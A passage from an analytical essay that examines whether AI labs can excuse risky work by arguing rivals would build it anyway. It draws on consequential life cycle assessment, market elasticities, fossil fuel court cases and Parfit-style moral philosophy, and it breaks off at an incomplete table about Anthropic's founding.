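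The table assumes that the rivals are as careful as the lab. If their service caused twice as many incidents per customer, they would add 120 incidents instead of 60, and cancelling would raise the total by 10. Similarly, Mayer and Slowik (2025) point out in *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions* that a well-regulated British oil field might displace oil that other companies produce under laxer rules or with methods that use more energy.

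The analyst also has to choose a time horizon. Ekvall distinguishes short-term effects, which are changes in how heavily producers use their existing capacity, from long-term effects, which are changes in the capacity they build or close. The terms describe the kind of effect, not when it happens. A change in electricity demand in 2050 will have its short-term effects in 2050, well after most of the long-term effects of a change made in 2020. In the data centre example, rivals whose chips are all busy could take on few new customers at first, but they might take on most of them after building more data centres.

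Long-term effects usually matter more for the environment than short-term ones, because a power station runs for decades. But in the energy models that Ekvall describes, the effects of a small change never end, because companies eventually have to replace each plant, so the choice of how far ahead to count is subjective.

Few analysts can run such a model for a single study. Ekvall describes a shortcut that Weidema and colleagues proposed in 1999. The analyst decides whether the short or the long term matters, identifies the market, checks whether demand is rising or falling, and finds out which producers can change their output. In a growing market, the analyst assumes that the extra production comes from the technology that is cheapest to expand. If demand is falling faster than old plants wear out, the analyst assumes that the change affects the technology that costs most to run. Demand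 for AI is growing, so the procedure would assign all of the replacement to the lab that could expand most cheaply. Ekvall considers the procedure a structured way to arrive at an assumption, because it treats each technology as either completely flexible or completely inflexible and ignores every motive except cost.

### How much rivals replace

The 60% replacement figure in the example comes from supply and demand. When one producer withholds a unit of a good, the price rises slightly. Some buyers then buy less and rival producers make more, until the two responses together make up for the missing unit.

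Economists measure the strength of each response by its elasticity. If a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 0.4%, demand has an elasticity of 0.4 (ignoring the minus sign). If the same rise increases rivals' output by 0.6%, their supply has an elasticity of 0.6. Write d for the first number and s for the second. For each unit that a small producer withholds,

fall in total output = d / (d + s)

With d = 0.4 and s = 0.6, total output falls by 0.4 of a unit and rivals replace the other 0.6.

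Rivals replace the whole unit only in the extreme cases where buyers want the same amount at any price (d is zero) or rivals can supply any amount at the current price (s is infinite). The size of the price change doesn't appear in the formula. A small producer barely changes the price, but that change affects every buyer in a very large market.

When a larger producer cuts output, its rivals replace less of it, because they make up less of the market. If the producer has a fifth of the market, its rivals have four-fifths, and the formula becomes d / (d + 0.8s). With the same elasticities, total output falls by 0.45 of a unit for each unit the producer cuts.

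For oil, there are estimates of the result. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), Lord Leggatt cited a United Nations report that drew on studies of elasticities. For each barrel that a region leaves undeveloped, the world burns 0.2 to 0.6 barrels less over the longer term. Other producers therefore replace between 40% and 80% of the oil. (Mayer and Slowik give 20% to 60% as the share replaced, but in the judgment that is the share that nobody consumes.)

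The formula is a poorer guide to AI, partly because companies can copy a model. A steelmaker can burn a tonne of coal only once, but any number of people can use copies of the same model if there are enough chips to run them. Counting units still makes some sense for a harm that grows with use, such as fraud, but less for a danger that depends on whether a capability exists at all, such as the ability to help someone design a pathogen. A replacement rate of 60% doesn't fit that kind of danger, because withholding a model may change almost nothing if a rival already offers an equally capable one, and otherwise removes the danger until somebody catches up.

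The formula also applies to firms that react only to the price, but frontier labs are few enough to watch each other. When one lab holds back, its rivals might feel less pressure and hold back too, so total output falls by more than the lab withheld. Or they might see a chance to take the lead and expand by more than the lab withheld. The formula can't represent either reaction, because d / (d + s) always lies between 0 and 1.

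Research is even harder to model with an elasticity, because an elasticity describes a smooth response and discoveries arrive in jumps. A smooth response is a reasonable approximation for a thousand mines, but not for a handful of research teams. A lab that cuts its research budget by a tenth might delay an important discovery by a year, or it might lose only experiments that would have failed.

Even so, the formula is a useful check on the claim that rivals would replace everything. Anyone who makes that claim would have to explain why buyers don't care about the price, why rivals can expand without limit, or which of the other mechanisms makes up the difference.

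### Removing a whole lab

The formula also requires the change to be small. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *ILCD Handbook* (2010), a guide to life cycle assessment, calls a change big if it exceeds 5% of capacity. Closing a frontier lab would usually be a big change by this standard. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies shares of about 7% to 10% for Anthropic and 4% to 5% for SpaceXAI. If the market is only the five best-resourced labs, even SpaceXAI has 10% of it.

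Removing a lab therefore has an incremental effect, and multiplying a marginal figure does not give its size. In the four-product market from the first section, for example, if customers buy one unit fewer, the maker of D cuts production and emissions fall by 10 kg. If they buy 20 fewer, D disappears from the market, the maker of C cuts production by 10 units, and emissions fall by 160 kg, or 8 kg per unit. If they stop buying altogether, emissions fall by 315 kg, or 7 kg per unit.

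Seven kilograms is also the average for this market. Ekvall notes that, in general, the consequential figure per unit equals the average for a decision-maker who can shut down a whole production system. No competitor is left to take over, so all of the system's emissions stop.

A regulator with authority over every lab in the world would be in this position. It could remove all 13 percentage points of risk by closing the three labs in the earlier example. It could use averages without going far wrong, unless people turned to something outside the system, such as models they had already downloaded. Lab A can close only itself, which would remove 2 points rather than its average share of 4.3.

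National regulators fall in between. If a country that hosts most of the frontier labs closed them all, foreign labs could replace only part of what they did, at least for some years. A country with one small lab has hardly more influence over total risk than the lab itself. The average figure can therefore be a much better guide for the first country's government than for the second's.

### "Someone else will supply it" in court

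Judges have often had to assess fossil fuel companies' argument that if their project doesn't go ahead, somebody else will supply the fuel.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, Australia, refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine. The mine would have caused at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, mostly when steelmakers used the coal. The company's expert, Dr Fisher, argued that without new Australian mines, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He thought emissions might even rise because Australian mines had some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

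The court found this unproven. India had begun to tax coal and tighten its pollution rules, and it might follow Australia's lead instead of approving a mine. There was also no evidence about how prices would affect substitution. The judgment relied partly on a 2017 American case, *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management*. The bureau had assumed that if it refused to lease land for coal mining, the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere. The appeals court found no support for this in the bureau's records and thought it contradicted basic economics.

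The Australian reasoning has a gap as an estimate of consequences. The court also found that existing and approved mines in Australia could meet current and likely future demand for coking coal, the kind used to make steel. It concluded that steelmakers didn't need Rocky Hill and that mining was unlikely to move abroad. But if other Australian mines would have sold steelmakers the same amount of coal, refusing Rocky Hill would have reduced emissions very little.

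The NSW Land and Environment Court also replied to the company that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because another project might cause it too. This principle concerns what authorities should permit, and it would hold at any replacement rate. The mine would have been refused anyway, because the court considered its planning, visual and social impacts enough to justify refusal.

*Finch* concerned six oil wells at Horse Hill in Surrey. The county council approved them after counting only the greenhouse gases the site itself would release. By three votes to two, the UK Supreme Court held that this was unlawful, because somebody would inevitably burn the oil and the resulting emissions were an effect of the project. The council could still have approved the wells after assessing those emissions. The two dissenting judges thought those emissions were a matter for national policy,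 not for a local planning authority.

Mayer and Slowik report that the court put the total emissions from Horse Hill's oil at nearly 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. They criticise it for not considering the uncertainty about replacement in this calculation. If the range of 0.2 to 0.6 barrels applies to Horse Hill, the wells would raise the world's emissions by about 2.1 to 6.4 million tonnes.

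The High Court examined replacement most closely three months later, in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others* (2024). West Cumbria Mining wanted to open a coking coal mine at Whitehaven in north-west England. It argued that each tonne it sold would keep a tonne of American coal in the ground, a claim known as perfect substitution. A planning inspector accepted that the mine would make little difference to the amount of coal burnt, because demand for coking coal follows demand for steel and the mine was too small to affect the price. The government then gave permission for the mine.

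The company's expert, Mr Truman, had some evidence. He described American mines as high-cost "swing suppliers" that expand when other countries' supply falls and contract when it returns. They had exported more after floods hit Queensland in 2010 and 2011, and less once Australian exports recovered. Opponents of the mine replied that his figures showed only 50% substitution. The company's own consultants, Wood Mackenzie, reported that Asian demand for the American coal was growing, so mines that lost European customers might sell to Asia instead.

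Mr Justice Holgate wrote that Truman had not tried to show perfect or nearly perfect substitution, and that the company had offered no estimate of a lower rate. According to Richard Buxton Solicitors' *Successful Challenge to Cumbria Coal Mine*, the government had already accepted that the court should quash the permission, and only the company still defended it. Holgate quashed the permission, and The Independent's *UK’s first coal mine in 30 years blocked by High Court* quotes him as calling the assumption of no net increase in emissions "legally flawed".

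The inspector's point about price is weaker than it sounds, because even a very small producer can have a proportionate effect on total output. His point about steel matters more. Someone could test whether steelmakers would burn the same amount of coal at any price, and if they would, then d is zero and substitution is perfect.

Some courts have accepted the companies' argument. Mayer and Slowik mention a 2012 decision of Queensland's Land Court, which later changed its position, and a 2021 Scottish judgment that appeared to accept it. They think most courts have rejected perfect substitution and were right to do so.

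These cases mostly show that companies claimed replacement was complete without doing the analysis to support it. None of them shows that replacement is low. A lab that justifies a risky project by saying that others would do it anyway is in much the same position. The evidence about the Queensland floods suggests that the lab could begin to support its claim by studying what happened to rivals' sales and release dates when one lab withdrew a model and when the model came back.

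### When effects come in lumps

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object to a different assumption, that the next unit of effort will achieve about as much as the last. They find it in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Charity evaluators in the movement divide a charity's past benefits by its costs, or compare the latest increase in each, and expect the next dollar to have a similar effect. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It works for mosquito nets, because the next net does about as much good as the previous one.

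It fails when benefits are lumpy. In their example, a farmer called Mnemosyne wants to clear rocks that take two people to move. The first worker achieves nothing alone. A farmer who expected the second to achieve no more than the first would never hire anyone.

Social customs can work in a similar way. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet had poor prospects of marriage when every other family followed the custom. The first families to stop hurt their daughters' prospects and changed little. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the custom collapsed within a generation.

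The AI industry might have tipping points like this. Suppose ten labs are considering a costly safety standard, and once enough of them have adopted it, customers will insist on it and the rest will follow. Nobody knows how many are enough, but every number from one to ten seems equally likely. If five labs adopt the standard and the others don't follow, the chance that the next lab tips the industry has doubled, from one in ten for the first lab to one in five for the sixth, because only five possible thresholds remain. A myopic marginalist would instead conclude that a sixth adoption is worthless, because the first five had no effect on the other labs.

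That calculation assumes that all ten thresholds are equally likely, which is a guess. Côté and Steuwer think that knowing only that a threshold lies between one and everybody is not enough information for an estimate. History may not help either. China was the only country that practised footbinding, so reformers had no earlier case from which to infer how many families were needed. For the same reason, Côté and Steuwer doubt that the Shapley value is a practical remedy, although it would work in principle.

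Ekvall's argument about the lights in one house handles lumpiness by multiplying the tiny chance that the household's choice tips an investment by the size of the power station. This method is easier to trust for electricity than for AI, because millions of households make similar choices and planners respond to the sum. There are only a few frontier labs, and each decides only once whether to enter the field. Labs may also know roughly how close they are to a tipping point. A lab that is the only one interested in a standard has less reason to expect its decision to tip the outcome than one whose four main rivals have already signed.

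Defenders of the evaluators' method can say that it is still better to choose measured benefits. Côté and Steuwer reply that a test unable to detect a kind of benefit gives no reason to think the benefit is absent. They accept that a donor may reasonably prefer known odds to unknown ones, but deny that rationality requires it. They also point out that when many donors repeatedly make that choice, money goes to health and income while causes like ending child marriage lose out. Among labs, the same preference would favour a filter that blocks a countable number of dangerous requests over any attempt to change the industry's habits.

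They conclude that evaluators can't rank some options against each other, but may be able to tell reliably that some programmes are better than others, even from unreliable estimates. They add that evaluators can still check whether an organisation is well run and tends to meet its own goals.

### Baselines that suit the person choosing them

Because nobody observes the baseline, the person making the estimate can choose a convenient one. For example, a lab that wants to build something has an incentive to believe that its rivals are about to build it anyway. Ekvall wants a method to give roughly the same result whoever applies it. He thinks consequential studies do worse on this than attributional ones, because a change of assumptions can turn a harm into a benefit.

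In the Whitehaven case, West Cumbria Mining said that it could export its coal to Asia if European demand dried up. It also said that American coal displaced from Europe would stay in the ground. Friends of the Earth, one of the groups that challenged the mine, pointed out that these claims conflict, because if Asian steelmakers would buy coal from Cumbria, they would presumably buy it from America too.

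Similar checks are possible for labs. If a lab assumes rivals would replace nearly all the harm it avoided causing, it should normally assume they would also replace most of the benefits, including useful products and medical research. If it takes credit for making rivals more careful, it should also count the ways its success makes them hurry. Writing down the baseline before the decision would help, as would letting someone with no stake in the result choose the replacement rate.

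Ekvall also suggests describing the results more modestly, as the consequences that analysts can foresee within their chosen method.

Weidema (2016), in *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, thinks critics exaggerate the problem. He argues that for decisions about the present, a consequential model needs no more assumptions than an attributional one. An attributional model can use recent data on how producers behaved on average, and a consequential model can use recent data on how they responded to changes. Over longer periods both need forecasts, and a precise extrapolation of the average is no better a guide than a less precise model of the responses that matter to the decision. This is convincing for products with a long record of changes in demand, but frontier labs provide a much shorter record, and their technology changes so quickly that past responses may be a poor guide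 to future ones.

Plevin and colleagues gave the other reply in 2014, arguing that uncertainty about consequences is itself relevant to the decision. The data centre example shows how a lab could apply this. If rivals are equally careful, cancelling reduces incidents even if they replace the whole service, so the lab doesn't need to know the replacement rate. If rivals cause twice as many incidents per customer, cancelling helps only if they replace less than 55% of the service. An estimate of 50% would then favour cancelling and an estimate of 60% would favour going ahead, but the choice would matter little because cancelling would change the total by only 10 incidents a year either way. If the plausible range ran from 20% to 90%, cancelling might prevent 70 incidents a year or cause 70 more, so the lab would have good reason to study its rivals before deciding.

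## Responsibility for harm that others would have done anyway

The mining companies mostly lost because they hadn't shown that other producers would replace all of their coal or oil. Suppose an AI lab did have good evidence that if it cancelled a dangerous system, a rival would release an equally dangerous one the same day. The lab might then say it isn't to blame for the harm.

Spelled out, "if we don't build it, someone else will" is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

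1. If the lab does not build the system, someone else will, and there will be just as much harm.
2. Causing harm is wrong only if there would otherwise have been less harm.
3. So the lab does nothing wrong by building the system.

The factual premise is hard to establish because it requires complete replacement, and the estimates for oil show only partial replacement. The argument also depends on a moral premise, which is easy to miss because the slogan doesn't include it, and which no evidence about rivals could establish.

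Even if both premises are true, the lab still needs some other reason to build the system. The argument also excuses only as much harm as a rival would have done, so a lab that is more careless than its likely replacement is responsible for the extra harm.

### Rescuers and gunmen

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the moral premise some support. It describes a hundred miners trapped by floodwater, who can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Five rescuers are available, and the fifth could instead save ten other people alone. If all five go to the platform, each one's share of the rescue is 20 lives. A fifth rescuer who chose the larger share would therefore join the others, and the ten people would die without any more miners being saved.

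Shares can also mislead in the other direction. If there are only four rescuers, each has a share of 25 lives. A rescuer who left to save 50 people elsewhere would save more than that share, but all hundred miners would die.

Parfit concludes that someone who wants to benefit people most should compare what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they didn't. This comparison of consequences takes full account of what others would do anyway. If a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and someone else is certain to save the life, Parfit says the rescuer should save the arm.

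But he also thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are each enough for the outcome, so removing one changes nothing. X and Y can each truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. The moral premise then implies that neither did wrong by shooting him, which is absurd.

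Parfit's remedy is to judge what people do together. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The guilty group is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire's conduct was irrelevant.

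Labs A and B in the altered three-lab example are in a similar position. The total risk stays at 11% if only one of them closes, but it would fall to 4% if both did. They are the smallest group that could remove those 7 percentage points, so by Parfit's test they are jointly responsible for them.

Someone can also be innocent under this test. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves another person's life in the only way possible, which kills the dying man at once and painlessly. If X had not used the poison, Y would not have acted and the man would have lived, so the guilty group is X alone. A lab that says it builds dangerous systems only because reckless rivals already do is claiming to be like Y. That claim holds only if the lab would otherwise have stayed out, its entry does not make things worse, and it does some good that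 justifies entering.

### A chemist with a replacement

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who is offered a job in chemical weapons research. George thinks nobody should do such work, but if he refuses, another scientist will take the job. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses the example to distinguish two ways an act can make no difference. One person's car journey may have too small an effect on the climate to matter. George's research might have a large effect, but another scientist's would have the same effect if he turned the job down.

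Under act consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best outcome, George does nothing wrong by accepting. In Williams's version, accepting may even be the better choice, because George needs the salary and the other scientist might do more dangerous research. Williams objected that the theory makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and so has no place for the idea that George is specially responsible for his own work.

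Parfit's group test doesn't settle George's case, because the other chemist hasn't done anything yet, whereas both gunmen fired. The smallest group that could prevent the research consists of George and everyone who would take the job if he refused, so the test would count people as wrongdoers merely for being willing to take it. Most replacement among AI labs would be like this. A and B are both already operating, but a lab that defends a new project by pointing to unnamed future competitors is in George's position.

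Another way to resist the defence is to look for consequences it overlooks. Glover (1975) wrote in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". George's refusal might make it easier for the next chemist to refuse. This is an objection to the factual premise, and its force depends on who hears about the refusal. A lab could have this influence if it publicly declines to build something and explains why, but probably not if it quietly drops the project.

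Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that the effects of single acts are enough, provided that blame depends on what people had reason to believe when they acted. If X and Y each fired without knowing about the other, each expected to kill and deserves full blame for attempted murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so the agreement made a difference. In the hard case, they had no agreement but each was certain the other would fire, and Parfit's answer depends on why they fired. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the group view and holds that intentions separate the permissible acts from the wrong ones.

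This narrows the defence a good deal. A lab that went ahead without checking its rivals' plans can't excuse itself by later finding that one of them was ready to do the same. A lab that helped start the race, for instance by persuading investors that somebody was bound to win it, is more like a gunman who agreed to shoot.

### Small chances of a large difference

Many consequentialists hold that one person's act makes a difference even in a large group. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes Alastair Norcross's version of the argument, which is about chickens. Suppose that Americans who eat chicken eat 25 birds a year each, and that farms respond only when demand falls by as much as 10,000 people eat. Someone who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing farms to breed 250,000 fewer birds. The expected effect is 250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 25 birds,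 the number that person used to eat. If this is right, the expected effect of one choice equals the average effect of all such choices.

Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The same arithmetic applies to a lab that calls its own contribution to the risk negligible. With about eight billion people alive, a lab that raised the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 would cause 80,000 expected deaths.

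Budolfson objects that the chance of crossing a threshold is often far smaller than the argument assumes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. Customers buy between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest almost at cost to a neighbour who burns them. He would print 25,000 the next month if customers bought more than 18,000. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st. Since customer purchases never come near 18,000, the real chance is almost zero. Budolfson thinks meat supply chains have similar buffers, because shops and wholesalers always have some meat left over.

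He says the same about switching off the lights at home, the example Ekvall used to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues partly that one household's saving disappears when the power company rounds its totals. But rounding creates thresholds. If the company rounds to the nearest thousand units, saving one unit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering the rounded total by a thousand. The argument from buffers is better, and it fits Ekvall's own doubts about northern Europe's spare capacity. Expected and average effects match when nobody knows how close the next threshold is, but Richard's customers know that it is far away.

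*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that buffers don't make an individual's reasons conflict with the group's. If the buffer is so large that one person has no reason to change, a group too small to use it up has no reason either. That is true of small groups, but if everybody stopped eating chicken, chicken farms would close, however much meat shops now throw away.

Nefsky raises a different objection in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* by comparing two drivers. Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, heats an indoor pool and often flies on holiday. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat and drives only now and then, to go hiking in the woods. One of Green's trips may emit as much as one of Lavish's Sunday drives and be no more enjoyable. If the expected harm of such a drive is too small to outweigh the fun, Lavish does nothing wrong, however often she drives. If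 it is large enough, Green acts wrongly too. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

The dilemma is less troubling when applied to AI labs. Condemning Green's one trip seems harsh because a drive is a small thing in an ordinary life. Training a frontier model is a large, deliberate project, so condemning it doesn't seem harsh if its expected harm outweighs its benefits, even when the lab has done nothing else wrong.

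Expected value gives George no reason to refuse the job if, as Venkatesh points out, somebody is certain to do the research whether or not he accepts. But few people in George's position can be certain of that. Suppose his research would do 100 units of harm, and there is a 95% chance that someone equally dangerous would replace him. Refusing leaves 95 units of expected harm, so it prevents 5. If the replacement would do 110 units of harm, refusing leaves 104.5, which is slightly worse than accepting. When replacement is nearly certain, whether refusing reduces expected harm can depend on whether the replacement is a few per cent more dangerous. George is poorly placed to judge that, and his salary gives him a motive to believe it. A lab that thinks itself a little safer than its rivals has the same problem.

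Some philosophers would say that taking part in a harmful project is wrong, whatever difference one makes. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that such reasons are not enough alone. In one example, ten thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart for men dying of thirst in the desert, and one pint gives each man only an extra drop. Telling someone to "do your part" assumes that the pint helps, which is what is in doubt. If the aim is only to express concern, holding up a banner would do as well. Nefsky holds that an act can help to bring about an outcome without itself making the difference.

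These objections are stronger against a duty to contribute than against a duty to abstain. George can refuse to make chemical weapons without thinking that his refusal reduces the world's stock of them. He may simply think that he shouldn't make them, and holding up a banner is not a substitute for refusing.

### What a company has to answer for

Life cycle analysts have had a similar argument about companies. In *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018) considered whether a socially responsible company should answer for its value chain, its supply chain or the consequences of its decisions. They held that responsibility concerns "consequences that can be meaningfully acted upon and changed". A company must therefore answer for whatever its decisions change, and it can choose whether to take responsibility for other activities in its supply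 chain.

Brander and colleagues give the example of a food company that buys wild fish from trawlers that damage the seabed. If other buyers would take the same fish, the company's purchases don't cause the damage, but Brander and colleagues say most people would still think the company had some duty of care. They call this role responsibility, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for the continuing care that someone owes because of their position, as parents owe care to their children. This responsibility doesn't depend on any particular decision.

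Their other objection is that a purely consequential approach gives a company no manageable list of things to answer for. Failing to act has consequences too, so the company would be responsible for every harm it could have prevented anywhere. Nobody could list all the actions it might have taken, let alone assess them. Brander and colleagues also point to the approach's lack of additivity.

They propose using the two methods in turn. The food company first draws up an attributional account of its supply chain, which includes the trawling, and sets a target, such as halving the damage in two years. It then makes a consequential estimate of each way to meet the target. Switching to farmed fish would remove the trawling from its own account, but other companies would buy the wild fish and the damage to the seabed would be just as great. So the company keeps its supplier and helps the trawlers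 change their gear.

A lab could do something analogous. Suppose many of the frauds committed with its model come through one business customer. Dropping the customer would improve the lab's record, but the fraudsters might follow the customer to a rival. Requiring the customer to check its users' identities could prevent more fraud, even if some of the remaining fraud still counted against the lab.

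Weidema and colleagues gave a good reply to the demand for shares when they argued that several parties can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity like mass. Parfit says the same about blame in his 1988 draft, where the two murderers don't get half the blame each. Brander and colleagues answer that full responsibility and additivity are compatible. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a power station reports its emissions as direct ("Scope 1") and its customers report the same emissions under Scope 2. Adding up Scope 1 alone gives roughly the true total. A lab, its cloud provider and its business customers could likewise each report the same incident under separate headings, and a regulator who wanted the total would add up the reports under only one heading.

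The two-step method doesn't settle what a company should do when it can reduce total harm more by acting outside its own account than inside it, a problem Ekvall raised with Brander and colleagues. For example, a lab might prevent 50 frauds by improving its own filters, or 100 by giving a better filter to its rivals. Weidema and colleagues would tell it to do whatever achieves most for the money. Brander and colleagues suggest reporting one figure for the company's own account and another that includes the outside effects, which encourages the more effective choice without requiring it. If the lab can do only one, and the estimates are sound, giving the filter away seems right. But the lab's estimate for its rivals will usually be much less certain than its estimate for itself.

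Weidema and colleagues continued the dispute in 2019 with another paper, and the letter *Attributional and consequential methods are both necessary for managing responsibility* replied to it. The case for both methods is convincing where there is a total to control. The argument from roles supports a weaker conclusion, because the food company needs to know which activities it should look after, but not its percentage of the world's trawling damage.

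### How far the ethical parallel holds

Brander and colleagues take up a suggestion, made by Ekvall and others in 2005, that attributional assessment resembles duty-based ethics and consequential assessment resembles consequentialism. Attributional assessment follows a rule, and in duty-based ethics an act is right if it conforms to a rule. Consequential assessment is close to consequentialism, since both compare the results of the available options and are impartial about whose actions produce those results.

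Measuring a lab's share of the total is only loosely connected to duty-based ethics. Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means forbids certain acts, whereas a rule that divides a power plant's emissions by price only produces a figure, and somebody still has to argue that the company has a duty to reduce it. Duties also don't shrink when more people share them. If George has a duty not to develop chemical weapons, working in a laboratory of ten doesn't reduce that duty to a tenth.

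People on either side of the ethical debate can use either kind of assessment. A consequentialist could support a levy based on market share because it would pay for useful research. Someone who believes in duties usually accepts some duty to do good, and has to estimate the difference an action makes to fulfill it. Parfit's example of the trapped miners shows that shares can be a poor guide to doing good.

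A lab's share of the risk doesn't refute the replacement defence, because no percentage that a rule assigns to lab A shows whether A was wrong to build its models. A critic who thinks A was wrong even though a rival would have done the same must appeal to a duty, to what the labs do together, or to a consequence that the defence left out.

### If every lab reasoned this way

A common reply to the defence that others would have done the harm anyway is to ask what would happen if everyone acted on it. Parfit calls this the Kantian test, under which people should do only what they could rationally will everyone to do. If every lab acts on the expectation that the others will build dangerous systems, they will all build them, even if every lab would have preferred that none were built.

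The test has well-known problems. Nobody could want everyone to be a doctor, or want there to be no doctors, yet being a doctor isn't wrong. A lab can also pass the test by choosing its rule carefully. The rule "Build only what someone else would certainly build anyway" seems harmless if every lab follows it, because a system that nobody else would build never gets built. Parfit describes a similar escape for people who don't contribute to a good cause. They can rationally will that nobody contributes who knows it would make no difference. The lab's rule can still go wrong, because each lab may build only because it expects the others to, and their building then makes those expectations correct.

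Suppose there are only two labs, and both want the lowest total risk. Each would be slightly more careful with a competitor watching. (The figures are invented.)

| | Lab 2 builds | Lab 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 builds | 11% | 12% |
| Lab 1 stays out | 12% | 0% |

If both labs are building, each could truthfully say that its departure would raise the risk from 11% to 12%. In Parfit's terms, the labs are on a "lower peak": either would make things worse by leaving alone, though they could reach the best outcome by leaving together. If the risk with both labs were 12% instead of 11%, they would be in a "flat valley". Leaving alone would then do no harm, and leaving would do a great deal of good if the other lab left too, so each should leave if there is any chance that the other will.

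On the lower peak, Lab 1's choice depends on the probability, p, that Lab 2 stays out. If Lab 1 builds, the expected risk in percentage points is 11(1 − p) + 12p = 11 + p. If it stays out, the expected risk is 12(1 − p). Staying out is better whenever p is more than 1/13, or about 8%. Lab 1 would therefore have to be more than 92% sure that Lab 2 will build before "someone else will" justifies building. Other figures would give a different threshold, but it will be high whenever restraint by both labs would reduce risk far more than one careful lab can by joining in.

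The Kantian test leaves out p, and Parfit warns that it can be disastrous to ignore what others will do. If Lab 2 has already started and won't stop, staying out only raises the risk. But the prediction about Lab 2 needs checking. Parfit imagines a credible joker who tells each of two people that the other will choose the worse option, so both choose it. A false rumour that a rival is close to a breakthrough could lead two labs to do the same.

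The calculation also assumes that Lab 1's choice carries no information about Lab 2's. That may be wrong if the labs have similar staff, read the same research and face the same investors. Suppose Lab 1 thinks there is a 5% chance that Lab 2 stays out, but would raise this to 30% if it learned that its own deliberations had led it to stay out. At 5%, the risk is 11.4% if Lab 1 stays out and about 11.1% if it builds. At 30%, the risk if Lab 1 stays out is 8.4%.

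Decision theorists disagree about which figure to use. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count, so if Lab 1's decision can't influence Lab 2's, Lab 1 should use 5% and build. Under evidential decision theory, what the choice indicates about the world also counts, so Lab 1 should use 30% and stay out. Parfit used neither theory in 1988. He thought that if two people both wanted the best outcome and knew this about each other, each would predict that the other would aim for it. Frontier labs can't be so sure of each other's aims, and they also want revenue.

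If Lab 2 can see what Lab 1 does, or hear its reasons, the two theories may agree, because Lab 1's restraint could then cause Lab 2's. Each lab could also promise to stay out if the other makes the same promise. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit notes that such an agreement works when people can communicate and trust each other to keep their word, but that unanimity is hard to get in a large group. Two labs, or even five, are more likely to reach it than a million motorists. If a lab defends itself by saying "someone else will" but hasn't asked the others whether they would stop, its defence lacks the most important evidence.

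## Entering the frontier and speeding up the race

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected other people to build powerful AI whatever they did. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. About five years later a group of its researchers quit after a dispute with its executives, and in 2021 they started Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. Each group of founders wanted a safer lab than the ones that worried them, but they also added a competitor to the field.

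According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains why the company thinks this requires building some of the world's most capable models. The company argues that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that are practical for competitors to copy, and gives it credibility with governments. It would not preserve that position in all circumstances, but thinks the opportunity would be hard to replicate. These are reasons for an existing company to stay at the frontier, and they don't show what founding the company changed. They were also written five years after the founding, by people with an interest in the answer.

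According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot by the summer of 2022. Some employees feared that releasing it would push other labs to rush out their own with less testing, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November anyway. Two years later, Amodei said he suspected waiting had been right.

When Anthropic held back Claude, OpenAI seems to have replaced it almost completely, since the first popular chatbot was delayed by a few months at most. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT after rumours spread that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If they hurried because of the rumours, Anthropic sped up the race without releasing anything.

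### Where the founders might have gone

Any estimate of how Anthropic's founding changed the total risk depends on what would have happened without it. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, or they might have left frontier work, for instance to do safety research at a university or to campaign against building larger models. Another lab might have hired the people and attracted the investors that Anthropic did.

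The three-lab example from earlier shows how much depends on this. A and B are careless, C is careful, and the risk is 13% with all three. Suppose C's founders came from A. (The 12% is from the original example, and the other figures are new inventions.)

| If C's founders had not started C | Risk without C | Effect of founding C |
|---|---|---|
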